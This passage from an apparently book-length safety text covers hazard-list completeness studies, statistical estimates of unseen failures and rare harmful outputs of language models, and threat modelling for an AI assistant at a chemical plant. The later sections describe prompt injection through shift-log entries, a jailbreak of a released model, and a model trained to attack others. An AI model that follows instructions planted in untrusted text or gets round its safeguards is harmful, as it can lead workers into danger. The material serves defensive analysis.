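These shares are judgements about analyses that nobody carried out. Knowing how an accident happened may make it easy to believe that a HAZOP would have caught it, which would make the shares too high. Using accident records could also make them too low, because plants often control the hazards they have identified, so unidentified hazards probably cause a disproportionate number of accidents. The gap between physical and management contributors is probably more reliable than either figure alone, since both biases could affect every group.

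### Plans that are nearly complete

British construction companies write method statements, which describe how they will do a job safely. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, examined the statements from three projects. As a substitute for all hazards, they used the hazards that each statement should have identified "based upon current knowledge". The highest share identified was 89.9 percent on a nuclear project, 72.8 percent on a railway project and 66.5 percent on a project that combined railway and general construction work.

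At most 6.7 percent of the statements identified every hazard they should have. This may seem hard to reconcile with a level of 89.9 percent, but a rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a job has 25 hazards (an invented number) and the writer has an 89.9 percent chance of listing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of listing all 25 is then:

0.899^25 ≈ 0.07

A writer this thorough would still omit at least one hazard from 93 percent of the statements. How much that matters depends on which hazards are missing, and in a percentage of this kind a loose cable counts the same as a toxic gas.

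### What construction workers notice

Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, measured how well individual workers recognize hazards. They recruited 287 workers from 57 American workplaces, with an average of 13 years in the industry. Each worker named the hazards in two photographs of construction work, from a set of 16. A panel of 17 safety professionals had already listed the hazards in every photograph.

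| Kind of hazard | Number in the photographs | Average share recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity, such as falls and trips | 46 | 60 percent |
| Electrical | 9 | 44 percent |
| Temperature | 10 | 43 percent |
| Motion, such as moving vehicles | 27 | 43 percent |
| Pressure, such as gas cylinders | 5 | 15 percent |
| Chemical, such as fumes and toxic dust | 13 | 9 percent |
| Radiation, such as ultraviolet light from welding | 5 | 5 percent |

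Training may account for part of this pattern. Albert, Pandit and Patil (2020), in *Focus on the fatal-four*, used the same kind of exercise, also with 287 workers, and pooled the answers of each crew. OSHA's construction training emphasises four causes of death: falls, electrocution, being struck by something, and being caught in or between objects. On average, the crews recognised 57 percent of the hazards in these categories and only 18 percent of the others. Individual crews recognised between 29 and 94 percent of the emphasised hazards.

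Albert and colleagues point out that their study was not an experiment, so it can't show that the training caused the difference. Visibility could also explain the difference, since an unprotected edge is obvious in a photograph and fumes often aren't. The results for pressure and radiation are also based on only five hazards each.

The chemical figure is worrying for a plant that uses solvent by the tonne, although people who handle solvent every day probably recognise the hazard more readily than builders do. The filter worker's own list is still useful, but she may need prompts for hazards she can't see. Uddin and colleagues suggest highlighting the neglected kinds in job hazard analysis templates, which they had not yet tested. They also limited their study to physical hazards that someone could observe on a site, so the photographs would not have included a phone message that wrongly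 dismisses a gas reading.

### A rival method as the yardstick

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared three HAZOPs of oil and gas facilities with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), a method he promotes. Before a PFFM meeting, someone follows the flow through the plant's drawings and lists how each component could fail and what mistakes an operator could make. The team then starts from that list instead of from guide words. The HAZOPs were real reviews, and the companies that commissioned them had been satisfied with the results.

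| Facility | Causes listed in the HAZOP | Causes listed with PFFM | HAZOP total as a share of PFFM total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy-oil facility upgrade | 62 | 93 | 67 percent |
| Natural-gas well | 72 | 119 | 61 percent |
| Delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil to break it down | 688 | 1,470 | 47 percent |
| All three | 822 | 1,682 | 49 percent |

The 49 percent is the ratio of the lengths of two lists, so it does not measure completeness. In one part of the heavy-oil facility, the ratio was 115 percent because the HAZOP listed more causes than PFFM did.

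The coking unit allows a better comparison because MacGregor removed the causes that were essentially the same in both reviews. That left 1,024 causes found only with PFFM and 95 found only in the HAZOP. The other 446 PFFM causes must have matched HAZOP causes, so the two reviews together found about 1,565. The HAZOP found about 35 percent of these, which is worse than the headline figure suggests, and PFFM found about 94 percent.

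The HAZOP teams tended to overlook events that disable several things at once, such as a power cut or the loss of the compressed air that operates the valves. They also assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings, and missed some equipment because the drawings were crowded. In the two smaller comparisons, MacGregor prepared the PFFM list from drawings without a full review. Most of what the HAZOPs added there was known only to operators and maintenance staff, such as problems with equipment location.

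MacGregor suggests that tired or hurried teams find fewer hazards. At the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP's share fell from 96 percent in the first part of the review to 20 percent in the last. But at the gas well it rose from 46 to 90 percent, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

Someone who promotes one of the two methods is not an ideal judge between them, and a list that is twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful. At the coking unit, PFFM identified more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but led to only about a third more recommendations. MacGregor responds that the company had already had time to act on the HAZOP's recommendations, so the later review would be expected to produce fewer.

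He also cites a study by Kaszniak of 21 major American incidents between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died. Failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard review was the most frequent contributing factor. The study shows that some omissions were serious, but not how often they occur, because it excluded plants that had no major accident.

### Published lists of AI risks

For AI, researchers can compare published lists with one another. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and sorted them into 24 subdomains, such as loss of privacy, cyberattacks and environmental harm. The documents covered 8 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. By the counts in their supplementary tables, only 13 of the 72 documents with usable entries covered more than half of the subdomains.

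Older figures are still in circulation. The 2025 version of the paper gave the widest coverage as 19 of 24 subdomains (79 percent), but also contained a figure of 70 percent. The 70 percent figure probably came from the first edition. In 2024 MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that the most comprehensive document, by Gabriel and others, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains then listed, or 70 percent. That document still covers 16, but there are now 24 subdomains, so its share is 67 percent.

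The list used in place of "all risks" is still growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives about 770 risk categories in August 2024 and over 1,700 in December 2025. Part of that growth is repetition, since many documents list the same risks in different words.

Coverage also depends on how finely one divides the risks. The document from NIST, the US standards institute, covers all seven of the repository's broad domains but only 10 of its 24 subdomains. At either level, a single relevant entry counts as coverage, however brief it is.

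A document with narrow coverage may have a narrow purpose. One of the two documents that cover a single subdomain, by Hammond and others, is about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, so it need not discuss privacy. A company needs to justify the limits of its own safety framework more carefully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Meta's framework for covering only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks without explaining the choice. Meta had limited the framework to catastrophic outcomes, which is a good reason to leave out minor harms but doesn't explain why it omits nuclear risks and loss of control over AI.

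Narrow coverage becomes a problem when a team uses one of these documents as a general checklist. Several subdomains that matter at the plant are missing from many of them:

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Example at the plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56 percent | The assistant misreads the situation during a maintenance shutdown |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34 percent | Someone plants a false entry in the shift log |
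| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 33 percent | Workers stop carrying their own gas meters |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16 percent | The assistant misunderstands messages in Polish more often than messages in English |

If the plant's team picked one document at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that it didn't mention over-reliance. Using all 24 subdomains as prompts would be better, and Slattery and colleagues recommend this for design reviews. The team would still have to make the connection between over-reliance and the gas meters itself.

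Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have two people independently extract and code every risk, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks in the same way. They also left out documents that covered only one sector, which might have been the most useful for a chemical plant.

### What the figures mean for the plant

Almost all of these studies count only hazards that somebody already knew about, so they tend to overstate completeness. Let s be the share of known hazards that a team lists, and k the share of the hazards really present that anyone knows about. If the list contains nothing outside the known set, its completeness is s × k. A team that lists 70 percent of the known hazards, at a plant where 80 percent are known, has a list that is 56 percent complete (both figures are invented):

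0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

None of the studies measured k. It is probably close to 1 for a solvent tank, because people have used solvents for generations. It is probably lower for a language model, because people have had only a few years to learn how such models fail, and each new version may fail differently.

The samples are also small and come from other industries. Seven Finnish process plants in the 1980s, three British construction projects and three oil and gas facilities are not enough to estimate the percentage of hazards missed at a plant with an AI assistant. The pattern in Suokas and Pyy's results is more useful. They judged that the methods would identify about twice as large a share of the physical contributors as of the contributors related to management and information. This might still be true, because a pump appears on the drawings and has a known function, while a habit of writing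 in the log late does not appear anywhere.

The assistant adds few physical parts to the plant. It mostly adds information and organisation: log entries, written instructions, updates from the supplier and a new source of orders. The next table applies the 1988 shares to two invented mixes of 100 contributors to possible accidents.

| Kind of contributor | Share identified | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
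| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | 0.66 | 70 | 30 |
| Human | 0.49 | 20 | 30 |
| Management and information | 0.33 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected number identified | | 59 | 48 |

The team's expected result drops from 59 to 48 even though its skill and methods are the same. The real drop could be larger or smaller, because the mixes are guesses and the shares may not apply to a modern plant. But a team that did well on the old ventilation system should not assume it will do as well on the new one.

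The model's place in a scheme from 1988 is debatable. It is equipment, which suggests the physical group, but it also interprets readings and directs people where to go, which was then a supervisor's job. The hall B case fits the second description better, since all the equipment was working and the mistake was in how the assistant interpreted the log.

Published lists of AI risks also rarely explain how people and AI systems interact to create a risk. Slattery and colleagues found that these lists attribute 42 percent of risks to AI systems and 38 percent to people. The remaining fifth involve an interaction between the two or have no clear cause. In hall B, workers had recorded one sensor fault after another, the assistant drew a conclusion from those records, and two people acted on it. An analyst who looked for the cause only in the model or only in the workers would have missed part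 of this.

Suokas and Pyy recommended adding detailed analyses of important human activities and developing new methods for diagnosing the state of the process. The plant could start with a separate meeting about how its people and programs decide that a gas reading is false. The maintenance technician, the control-room operator and the supplier's engineer may well give three different answers, and each difference between their answers belongs on the hazard list.

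## Estimating what has not yet been found

Because the assistant is new, the plant's team has no accident records or expert panel to check its list against, but the team can still use its own data to estimate how much is missing. If two teams have written lists, the overlap between them can be used to estimate the total number of hazards. If the assistant has run for a while, the number of kinds of failure seen only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next session will bring a new kind. These calculations take minutes, but the results can be badly wrong.

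### Two lists and their overlap

To estimate how many animals live in an area, biologists catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. Caseley and colleagues applied this method, called capture-recapture, to hazard lists from two teams. They treated one team's list as the tagged animals and the other's as the second catch.

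Let N be the unknown number of hazards, N1 and N2 the numbers that the two teams list, and N12 the number on both lists. Suppose the second team is just as likely to find a hazard that the first team missed as one that it found. The share of the second list that also appears on the first should then be about the same as the share of all hazards that the first team found:

N12 / N2 = N1 / N, and therefore N = N1 × N2 / N12

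In the earlier invented example, two teams in hall B listed 30 and 25 hazards, 40 of them different. So 15 hazards were on both lists, and the estimated total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. The hall had 60 hazards, so the estimate is too low, but closer than the 40 the teams found.

### The two defence contractors

Caseley and colleagues used hazard lists from two companies competing to supply the same British military equipment. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent almost the same time on related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor matched the two lists halfway through this phase of the project. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, did the same at the end.

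| | Halfway | Halfway, without optional features | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards listed | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |

By this estimate, each contractor had found roughly half the hazards by the midpoint and more than 85 percent by the end. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured, which may be true, but the fall in the estimated total from 84 to 47 exaggerates the progress. Part of the fall came from dropping optional features the customer had considered. Even without those features, the first auditor had counted 56 different hazards, nine more than the estimated total at the end. The contractors may have merged or deleted entries as their designs developed, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries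 as the same hazard.

Matching entries takes judgement. The auditors could reasonably match "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level", although the second might also mean noise that reveals a position to an enemy. One contractor's "human error" corresponded to three entries on the other's list, for stressful working conditions, poor training and poor manuals. These decisions affect the estimate considerably. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 55, and the estimated number of hazards missing from both lists would have risen from about one to nearly four.

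The unmatched entries are useful whatever the total is. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. The defence ministry told the winning contractor about its possible omissions, which could be found by comparing the two lists without a formula.

The auditors' matches also made it possible to compare severity ratings. The contractors gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. They differed by one grade on seven, by two grades on three, and by three grades on two, which one contractor rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Some differences had good explanations, such as one design's use of more toxic materials. But two competent teams can agree that a hazard exists and still disagree about whether it could kill someone.

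### Why the estimated total tends to be too low

The formula works only if the two teams' findings are independent. In practice some hazards are easier to find than others, and both teams find the easy ones.

Suppose a hall has 60 hazards (the numbers are invented) and two teams each list the ones they find. Thirty hazards are obvious, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of them. The other 30 are obscure, and each team has a 10 percent chance of finding each of those. On average, each team lists 30 hazards and the two lists share 24.6. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 24.6, or about 37, so each team would believe it had found about 82 percent of the hazards when it had found half.

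More generally, let p and q be the chances that the first and second team find a given hazard. For long lists, the estimate comes out at about

N / (1 + c), where c = covariance of p and q / (mean of p × mean of q)

The covariance is positive when hazards that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other. In the example, c is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, and 60 / 1.64 is again about 37.

The estimate can also be too high. If chemists write one list and programmers the other, the lists may share very few hazards, which inflates the estimate. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. But two teams of safety engineers usually have similar training and work from the same drawings and guide words, so an underestimate is more likely, and the plant should treat the result as a rough minimum. A large gap between the estimate and the list is a good reason to keep looking, but a small gap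 is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete. Caseley and colleagues give the example of a list of 20 hazards that all appear on another team's list of 30. The estimate is 30, which is right if the longer list is complete but far too low if the second team did a cursory job and wrote down only the hazards that were easy to find.

Two lists from the same language model are an extreme case. Suppose the team gives a model the same description of hall B twice and gets 30 hazards each time, with 28 in common. The formula gives a total of 32. At best, this estimates how many hazards the model would mention if the team kept repeating the request. A hazard that the model never mentions can't reduce the overlap, so it has no effect on the result. Rewording the request will probably make the lists differ more without bringing out the hazards the model misses. The filter worker's list would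 make a better second list.

### Failures that have occurred only once

Once the assistant is running, even in a trial, the plant can apply the Good-Turing estimate to records of past sessions to estimate the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. A session is one exchange between a worker and the assistant, and for simplicity we assume that each session shows at most one kind of failure.

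If one record is drawn at random from n session records, its kind of failure appears in none of the others when that kind occurred exactly once among all n. If f1 kinds occurred once, the chance of drawing such a record is f1 / n. The next session compares with the n records in nearly the same way as the drawn record compares with the others, so the chance that it shows a new kind of failure is also about f1 / n.

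The algebra shows how close the two chances are. If a failure of kind x occurs in a share p(x) of sessions, the average chance that session n + 1 shows a new kind is the sum over all kinds of

p(x) × (1 − p(x))^n

The average value of f1 / n is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n, which is slightly larger. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives an upper limit of 2 / (n + 1) for this bias, which is less than 0.1 percentage points for 2,000 sessions.

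Suppose the plant's team reviews 2,000 sessions and finds 18 kinds of failure that occurred exactly once (invented figures). The chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 18 / 2,000, or 0.9 percent. At 300 sessions a day, the team should expect two or three new kinds on the first day. Chance affects this estimate far more than the bias does, since another 2,000 sessions could easily have given 12 such kinds, or 24.

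The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the failures. If it files them all under "wrong instruction", no kind will have occurred only once and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every differently worded mistake as its own kind, the estimate will equal the whole failure rate. One sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same control would prevent both. The team should choose its rule before counting, so that it can't merge kinds until the estimate looks acceptable.

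Someone also has to notice each failure for it to be counted. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees from testing cover only the kinds of error that the tester's checks can recognise. "Go into hall B and replace the gas sensor" looks like an ordinary message in the log. A reviewer who doesn't know that the gas was real would mark the session as a success and leave the hall B case out of the count.

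### Testing software like a rainforest

Software testers face much the same problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software to make it crash. Böhme describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company said it relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

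*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes borrowing statistics from ecologists, who estimate how many insect species a rainforest contains after catching only some of them. Each input to a program is like an insect, and the path it takes through the code is its species. An input that causes a crash counts as a separate species. So if no crash has occurred yet, the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

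His main example was a week of fuzzing on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The tester could use these figures to decide when to stop. The usual alternative, the time since the last new path, was much less reliable and could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

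Böhme also estimated the total number of paths from how many had occurred once and how many had occurred twice. This worked less well. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400, and those at 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. The chance of finding something new is generally easier to estimate than the number of things left to find, because a thousand extremely rare paths hardly affect that chance.

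Böhme cites an old objection to any such extrapolation. Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave completely differently on two similar inputs. Böhme responds that these estimates use only the frequencies of different behaviours in a random sample, so they don't depend on continuity. This is a good answer for inputs from the same source as the sample, but it doesn't help with inputs from anywhere else.

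Even the fuzzer's inputs were not a fixed random sample, because modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variations of it. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the test, an effect Böhme calls adaptive bias. In 2018, after running a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months, he reported that the estimates performed well despite this bias and improved as testing went on.

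In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for ordinary random testing substantially underestimated the true risk when the fuzzer adapted. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing even though reaching the acceptable risk would require a test orders of magnitude longer. They proposed new estimators to correct for the bias.

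The plant's testers could easily cause the same bias. If one of them sees a strange answer about sensor faults, she will naturally try ten variations of the question. This is a good way to find hazards, but those ten sessions are not a random sample, so the team should estimate the chance of a new failure from ordinary sessions only.

The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely visited region. The hundredth test enters it and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time, which brings the number that have run only once to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that ran at least one of these pieces of code, and there are three, so the estimate is 3 percent. On real programs, this correction reduced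 the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. If one confused session shows five new failures, the plant can likewise count the session once.

### When no failure has appeared

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. The Good-Turing estimate is then zero, which is too optimistic, but there is a simple upper limit. Suppose each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

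(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 3 / n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The next table applies this limit to a service with a million uses a day and to the plant's assistant, with an invented figure of 900 messages a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | At a million uses a day | At the plant |
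| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 failures a day | 9 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | About 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day | About 1 every 4 months |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 a day | About 1 every 3 years |

A team that runs 3,000 tests without seeing a dangerous message still cannot rule out roughly one such message a day at the plant, or a thousand failures a day in a service used a million times a day. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell.

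The plant would need 333 days of normal messages to reach the third row, and someone would have to check every message. The count should restart whenever the supplier installs a new version of the model. Running 30 test questions 100 times each can't replace this, because the resulting 3,000 trials are evidence only about those 30 questions.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate very small failure rates without millions of trials. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that ordinary sampling is inadequate because, if a failure is much rarer than one in n, n trials will almost always show none, whether the true rate is one in 10 billion or far smaller.

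"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested alternatives to ordinary sampling on three very small language models. To establish the true probabilities, each model was first run on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion were chosen. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and corrected for how unusual those inputs are. The other group examined the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to extreme ones. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods worked better. The outputs were single tokens (words or parts of words) and the inputs were artificial strings, so the tests were very different from a case such as a message about a gas sensor.

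Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied full answers from larger models. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74 percent of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For the model that did best, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. A test that asks each question once would miss nearly all of the requests that can lead to a harmful answer.

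To avoid generating 10,000 answers, they altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated rate = average of (probability under original / probability under altered copy), counting harmless answers as zero

As an invented example, suppose the altered copy gives 100 dangerous answers out of 1,000, and each is 500 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimated rate of dangerous answers from the original is then 100 / 500 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the experiments, it matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

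The rates were extremely sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the rewrite with the highest estimate, it was 19 percent. The plant's workers will phrase the same question in many ways, and in two languages, so a rate for one phrasing is of little use on its own.

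Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by forecasting the worst case over many questions. They measured the chance of a harmful output for each question in a small test set and found that the highest chances grew in a regular way as the set got larger, so they could fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, about a third of the worst-case forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast, but at the plant an error that large could mean one dangerous message every year instead of one in ten years.

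The choice of method should depend on which error does more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on small models. Methods that searched for inputs sometimes found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate. The paper's own method generally did better than that one when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, but the overestimating method could do better when the penalty for underestimates was heavy. A false alarm at the plant might take up an engineer's afternoon, and an underestimate might lead to a death, so the plant should prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

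All these methods require someone to define the failure first. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model wrote a toxic story, then changed the definition by lowering the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. Two methods that had concentrated their sampling on the original definition now gave estimates about 60 percent too low. Their own method samples from the unaltered model and spends more effort on unfinished stories that seem to be heading towards the failure. Most versions of it were off by no more than a few percent. In another test, for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the results of individual runs still varied by more than the estimate itself.

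Rare-output methods can show that a listed hazard, such as "the assistant sends someone into gas", is more or less likely than the team thought, but they can't reveal a hazard that nobody has defined. The Good-Turing estimate covers undefined kinds of failure, but it gives only their combined probability and doesn't identify them.

Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's internal weights, which a plant that rents its model probably won't have. The plant could ask the supplier to run the estimates, using the plant's instructions and excerpts from its shift log. The experiments also covered only single answers to single questions, whereas the assistant works from a log that builds up over weeks.

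### When future use differs from the sample

Every estimate from trials depends on future use resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. The 3 / n limit depends on the same assumption, which attackers deliberately violate.

The plant can check part of this with its own records. Suppose that only 40 of the 2,000 reviewed sessions took place during a maintenance shutdown, but that they produced 10 of the 18 failures seen once (invented figures again). The estimates are then very different:

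| Conditions | Sessions | Kinds seen once | Chance of a new kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal production | 1,960 | 8 | 0.4 percent |
| Shutdown | 40 | 10 | 25 percent |
| Together | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9 percent |

The combined figure of 0.9 percent is too high for a normal day and far too low for a shutdown. Separate estimates for night shifts, contractors and messages in Polish might show similar differences. But if no shutdown had taken place during the trial, it could not have produced the 25 percent figure.

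None of these calculations measures how severe the unseen failures are. To work out the expected harm, the team would have to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its severity and add up the results, but the Good-Turing estimate supplies only the sum of the probabilities. At 300 sessions a day, 0.9 percent is about 1,000 sessions a year with a kind of failure that was absent from the first 2,000. Those sessions might all involve misspelt names and do little harm, or one in a thousand might send a worker into solvent vapour, which is about one worker a year.

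The 18 kinds of failure the team has seen once may not show how severe the unseen kinds are. All 18 could be minor, yet a lethal kind that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have had only a 2 percent chance of appearing in the team's 2,000 sessions.

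## Failures that an attacker looks for

When we estimate failures from past sessions, we treat them as events that occur at some rate. Adversarial failures occur because someone searches for them, so their frequency depends on how hard that person tries and how much he learns from each attempt.

Suppose the assistant has 100 weaknesses, and each causes one minor accident a year. An attacker who needs only one working weakness tests them in random order, spending ten minutes on each. The table shows the effect of fixing them (all figures are invented).

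| Weaknesses still open | Accidents a year | Attacker's average number of tries | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | Just under 3 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 51 | About 8.5 hours |

With m weaknesses open out of 100, the attacker needs 101 / (m + 1) tries on average. Closing 95 of the 100 prevents 95 percent of the accidents but delays him by less than three hours. He can reuse the weakness he finds, or tell other people, who will need only one try. If the plant closes that one too, he can look for another.

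Some attackers already know the cheapest way in. If r is how often a weakness causes an accident and c is what it costs to exploit, then for m open weaknesses:

accident rate = r1 + r2 + … + rm

attacker's cost = the smallest of c1, c2, …, cm

Fixing any weakness reduces the expected number of accidents, but only closing the cheapest one to exploit raises the minimum cost of an attack. That cost then rises only to that of the next cheapest weakness. For example, if the two cheapest weaknesses cost $50 and $60 to exploit, closing the first adds $10 to the attacker's costs, while closing any other weakness instead adds nothing. A team that ranks its fixes by expected accidents could therefore work for a year without making an attack any harder.

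A single weakness can also have large consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions after a fix.

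### Drawing up a threat model

Security engineers plan for attackers with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. The plant's team can write one in five steps.

It starts with the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to damage, steal or control. These include the workers' lives, the fans, the personal data on the phones and the assistant's ability to send a warning.

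Next, the team lists possible attackers and their motives. These might include a dismissed contractor with a grudge, an extortionist, a thief who wants hall A empty for an hour, and a worker who wants the alarms to stop. An attacker's motive changes which failures are serious. The team may have rated a false evacuation alarm as a nuisance in the hazard list, but the thief could use one to empty the hall.

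The team then lists what each attacker can see and change, and how often he can try. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for a model trained at OpenAI to attack other models. This attacker can alter one search result or a few unimportant files, but no privileged ones. It sees only part of the target's situation and can query the target a limited number of times. Its goals include stealing data and running untrusted code. A contractor at the plant might have more tries, because he can write in the shift log every day for months.

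The fourth step is to trace routes from that access to the assets. On one route, a log entry changes how the assistant assesses a sensor, and the resulting message can lead a worker to walk into hall B. The hall B case followed this route by chance, after a run of real sensor faults. An attacker could report false faults instead of waiting for real ones, so the accident rate in past records is of little use for estimating how often an attacker could cause the same outcome.

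Finally, the team decides how far to trust each input. This is especially important for a language model, because it receives both instructions and information as text. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source leads the model to follow instructions it should have ignored. The entries below are invented, and the last row covers text written by outsiders.

| Input | Who can write or alter it | What the assistant should do with it |
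| --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | Two named managers | Follow them |
| Workers' replies | Anyone holding a plant phone | Treat them as requests and reports that cannot change the managers' rules |
| Gas readings | Anyone who can reach a sensor | Treat a high reading as gas, and compare a low one with nearby sensors |
| Staff entries in the log | Anyone at a log terminal | Treat them as reports, never as proof that a hall is safe |
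| Contractors' entries and pasted delivery notes | People outside the company | Use them as information and ignore any instructions in them |

The third column describes the intended behavior, which may differ from what the model does. Wallace and colleagues explain that developers train models to rank their sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. Training makes models follow this ranking more reliably but doesn't guarantee that they always will. The team should test the model on every row, and use safeguards outside the model for the rows where a mistake could kill someone.

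A threat model is still a list, and it can omit an attacker or an attack route just as a hazard list can omit a hazard. Its assumptions also limit any test based on it. In OpenAI's threat model, the attacker could not access privileged files, so the test results are not evidence about an attacker who has stolen a manager's password.

### Enumerating badness

Operators can defend a plant by listing known attacks and blocking them, or by listing permitted actions and blocking everything else. Marcus Ranum, the inventor of the proxy firewall, called the first approach "enumerating badness" and put it among the six dumbest ideas in computer security. In the passage reproduced in Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), he compares the 75,000 or more viruses that a typical antivirus package recognises with the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own machine. The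 list of 30 is much easier to keep track of, and only the owner adds to it, while strangers can create new viruses at any time.

The criticism applies to hazard lists, which also record known bad things. For the fans, the plant can follow Ranum's advice with a one-line rule that permits only speeds between half and full.

Text is harder to restrict. The plant cannot write a short list of legitimate log entries, but it could limit the assistant's messages to 30 approved sentences. This would stop an outsider from making the assistant send workers any other message, but it would also block an unusual warning that somebody needed.

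Even then, the approved sentences would probably include "Go into hall B and replace the gas sensor", which is dangerous only if there really is gas in the hall. A list of permitted actions limits what an attacker can make the assistant do, but not when the attacker can make it do it. Ranum did not present such lists as a complete solution. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a programmer's summary of his essay, accepts lists of bad things as spot fixes but calls them "fatally flawed" as the main defence.

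### Red teaming as a search

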